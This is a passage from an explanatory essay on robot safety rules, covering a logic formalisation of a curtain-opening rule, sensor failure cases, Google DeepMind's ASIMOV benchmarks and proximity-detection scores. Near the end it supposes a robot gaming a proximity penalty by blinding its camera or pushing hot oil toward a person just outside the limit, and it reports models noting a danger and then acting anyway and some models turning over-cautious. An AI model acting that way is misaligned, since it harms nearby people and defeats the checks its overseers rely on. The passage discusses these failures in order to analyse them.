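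A camera could detect whether the user is dressed, but the robot would then have to film them undressed to follow a rule meant to protect their privacy. The team could instead have the robot ask, or fit a sensor that reports only "dressed" or "undressed" and keeps no image. Later, a psychologist worries about the robot leaving someone who is panicking in a dark room. The team adds the exception for distress and has to check the robot's abilities again, this time for a way to recognise distress.

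Troquard and colleagues turn the finished rule into three statements that must all hold. With words in place of their single letters, these are

$$\text{asks} \land \text{dressed} \to \text{open}$$

$$\text{asks} \land \neg\,\text{dressed} \land \neg\,\text{distressed} \to \text{keep closed} \land \text{explain}$$

$$\text{asks} \land \neg\,\text{dressed} \land \text{distressed} \to \text{open}$$

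The symbols ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "if ... then". The robot has to sense everything to the left of an arrow, and its duty is on the right.

Much of the analysis by Troquard and colleagues concerns the word "unless". They show that "Open the curtains unless the user is undressed" requires the robot to open them when the user is dressed, but doesn't forbid opening them when the user is undressed. If it did, the exception for distress would contradict the rule. Their example is Ana, who attends a meeting unless she is in Rome. Someone can add, without contradiction, that she may attend remotely if she is in Rome. The rule therefore has to state separately what happens when the "unless" condition is met.

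The logic settles what the robot should do for every combination of readings, but each reading can be wrong.

| Real situation | Robot's mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Undressed and calm | It classifies the user as dressed | It opens the curtains on an undressed person |
| Undressed and calm | It detects distress | It opens the curtains on an undressed person |
| Undressed and highly distressed | It misses the distress | It explains to a panicking person why the curtains are closed |
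| Dressed and calm | It classifies the user as undressed | It refuses, and tells a dressed person they are undressed |

A reading can also be missing. One of the languages Troquard and colleagues suggest for running the rules is Prolog, which treats anything it can't prove as false. Their rules use the symbol "dressed", so if the sensor breaks, the program will treat the user as not dressed and keep the curtains closed unless it has evidence of distress. If the symbol were "undressed", the same fault would make the robot open them. ALIA's ban has the more dangerous default, because a robot that has heard nothing about Mary treats her as not a person.

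Rewriting a rule to suit the sensors can also change what it protects. The nurse was concerned about the user's dignity. If the team replaces "undressed" with "more than 40 percent of the skin is bare", which a sensor can measure, the robot will refuse to open the curtains for a man in shorts who is about to exercise, but will open them for a woman whose hospital gown has fallen open at the back.

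The rewrite is still an improvement, because a rule about dignity that the robot can't test would not have protected anyone either. But people may forget that the rule was rewritten. Once the program contains only the 40 percent version, an inspector can confirm that the robot follows it perfectly without ever learning about the gown. The team should keep the original wording beside the measurable version, with a list of the cases where the two are known to differ.

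### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's approach relies on a large model to interpret words such as "person" and "undressed". The model is given a *robot constitution*, a set of rules in ordinary language, to guide its choice of what the robot should do. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) developed a way to generate such rules automatically. They also built the first ASIMOV benchmark, which tests a model's judgement with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They drew on real scenes and hospital injury reports, then used software to generate more text and images. Hospital reports are useful because they include accidents that a programmer might not think to list.

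Google DeepMind followed with a second version, which has three parts according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for regulating robots in use. The first tests how well a model judges the likelihood and severity of an injury in a written or filmed scene. The second tests whether the model respects the limits of a particular robot body, such as its reach or how much force it may use. The third tests whether the model notices a danger developing in a video.

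The models did better with text than with video, none reasoned well enough about the limits of a specific body, and the smaller models that can run on a robot scored lower than the large ones that run in data centres. These weaknesses would make a robot less safe than a written test suggests, because a robot in a kitchen has to work from video, with its own arms, and sometimes without a network connection.

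Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which was released with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 and tests models that direct a robot rather than just comment on a scene. The model must refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits. It must trigger a protective stop if the hardware fails or a person comes too close. It must also withhold tasks that the robot's movement model is unlikely to complete, and ask a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

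This better matches the failures in the earlier examples. Briggs's robot needed to ask before going straight, and Connell's had no way to detect that it had no information about what Mary was. The launch posts gave scores for two other safety tests but not for ASIMOV-Agentic, whose scores are in a separate technical report, according to Utomo (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2*.

### A person within one metre

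The first measures how well a model keeps to physical constraints while reasoning about a task, and the second measures whether it detects people within a metre. Utomo lists the results for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the embodied reasoning model, alongside those for its predecessor and two general-purpose models of the time.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
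| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

The three best models all did worse at detecting people than at following instructions. For Opus 5, the gap was almost 19 points. A model can therefore be very good at following the instruction "Stop if a person is within a metre" and still often fail to stop, because it hasn't detected the person. ER 1.6 was poor at both, although Google had released it for robots only a few months earlier.

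These scores come from judging scenes, which is easier than stopping a moving robot in time. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model also halted a humanoid when someone came near and let it resume only once the area was clear, but they don't say how many times they tried this or how quickly the robot stopped.

Utomo points out that the version of ER 2 for live video accepts only one image per second from outside developers. Someone walking at a normal pace of 1.4 metres per second could be 1.3 metres away in one image, outside the limit, and touching the robot before the next, so even a perfect score on single images would not prevent the collision.

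False alarms are a problem too. A 93 percent score counts both missed people and false detections as errors, without separating them. If the model wrongly detected someone in 7 percent of empty scenes and checked once a second, the robot would stop about four times a minute. One needless stop is a minor inconvenience, as moving a mug away from the stove was, but nobody would keep a robot that stopped this often all day. *LEASH* (2026), which tests robots controlled by large models, finds that some models become too cautious when people are present.

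One answer is to have a separate program enforce the stop instead of the language model. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) says that limits such as halting when a human is within 0.5 metres are trivial for a simple monitoring program to enforce, whereas a language model may refuse safe actions or allow unsafe ones. The program can check the distance hundreds of times a second, but it needs the distance to a human, and a rangefinder measures distance without identifying the object. If the program stops for everything within half a metre, the robot can't work at a table. If it stops only for people, it still depends on recognising them.

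A sensible design would use both the fast program and the model. The program could slow the robot whenever anything unexpected came close, and the model could then decide whether it was Mary or a chair. *LEASH* adds similar checks at three points: on the task, on each action, and before the robot commits to it. The check on each action does much the same job as ALIA's ANTE stage, but can use a far better test for "person".

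Google DeepMind doesn't present its own test as a safeguard to rely on. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Taken literally, that excludes much ordinary housework near a stove. According to *ARC*, passing ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't certify a whole robot or determine what it may do at a particular site.

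Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, describing it as safer, more dexterous and more reliable. The July scores don't apply to it because they are for the model that reasons and gives instructions, whereas 2.5 is a vision-language-action model that produces the movements.

### "Harm"

A robot can use a camera to look for a person, but harm has no single sign to look for. A force sensor can register a hard collision, but it would register nothing unusual if the robot handed aspirin to someone who can't tolerate it or opened the curtains on an undressed user. Winfield's robot used entry into a marked area as a proxy for harm, and the proximity test uses a distance of less than a metre. Like collision force, each of these proxies covers one way of hurting someone.

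Many people who build robots on large models expect broad training to let the models judge cases that nobody listed, because the enormous amount of human writing they learn from includes accounts of scalds, allergies, humiliation and grief. The scores give this view some support. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both followed more than 90 percent of the safety instructions, although neither was built for robots.

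ER 1.6 is evidence that a robotics model doesn't always apply such knowledge. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the first ER model as keeping the general abilities of the Gemini model it was built on. If ER 1.6 kept them too, it presumably had extensive knowledge of injuries, yet it failed more than half the time on safety instructions. The test instructions also state which constraints to respect, so a high score doesn't show that the model would identify a harm nobody had mentioned.

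The opposite worry is that a capable system may satisfy the test for harm but miss what people meant by it. Suppose a developer trains a robot to finish its chores and subtracts points whenever its camera detects someone within a metre. The robot can avoid the penalty by staying away from people, as the developer intended, but also by pointing the camera at the floor or sliding a pan of hot oil along the counter towards someone 1.1 metres away. All three get full marks, as with a reasoning shortcut. A better planner is more likely to find the last two because it searches more widely. The robot could find such gaps simply by maximising its score, without the malice that led Briggs's operator to look for them.

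Supporters of broad training can reply that a model with a real grasp of harm would see that hiding the camera defeats the purpose. It probably would if asked, but in Alt's experiment with the aerosol and the hot hob, models often pointed out the danger and then went ahead. So besides giving a model the concept of harm, the developer has to make sure that training rewards acting on it.

Until now, people have often supplied the missing test themselves. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* observes that an AI system that aims to cause physical harm usually has to persuade a human to carry it out, and that a robot body removes this obstacle. A human asked to move the oil might have refused, or at least asked why.

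A developer can test whether a robot has learned only to keep its distance from people by building pairs of scenes in which distance is a poor guide to harm. In one scene, Mary stands half a metre from the robot, behind strong glass. In the other, she is two metres away, at the top of a stepladder that the robot is about to move. A robot that has learned only distance will stop in the first scene and continue in the second.
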